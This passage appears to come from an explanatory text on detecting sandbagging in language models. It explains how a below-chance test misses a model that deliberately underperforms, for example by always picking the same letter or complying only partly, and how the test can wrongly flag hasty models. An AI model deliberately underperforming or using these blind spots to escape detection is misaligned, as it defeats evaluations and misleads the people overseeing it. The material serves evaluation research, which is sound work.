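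A small model that a user tells to do badly may also escape detection without any clever strategy. It may pick the same letter every time, which scores exactly at chance if the right answers are spread evenly over the letters. It may follow the instruction on only some questions. Or it may know so few of the answers that deliberately getting them wrong barely lowers its score. If it knows 10% of the answers (*a* = 0.1) and gets all of those wrong, its expected score on two-option questions is 45%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing on a test of 100 questions.

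The below-chance test can also wrongly flag a hasty model as failing on purpose. In Anthropic's misleading codebases, a model that guesses from the names gets the wrong answer. If such questions offered two options, a hasty model would score far below chance without intending to fail. The test is therefore valid only on questions where a guess is as likely to be right as wrong. It also can't be applied to most of the work discussed in this section, because a bug fix or a proof has no chance level.
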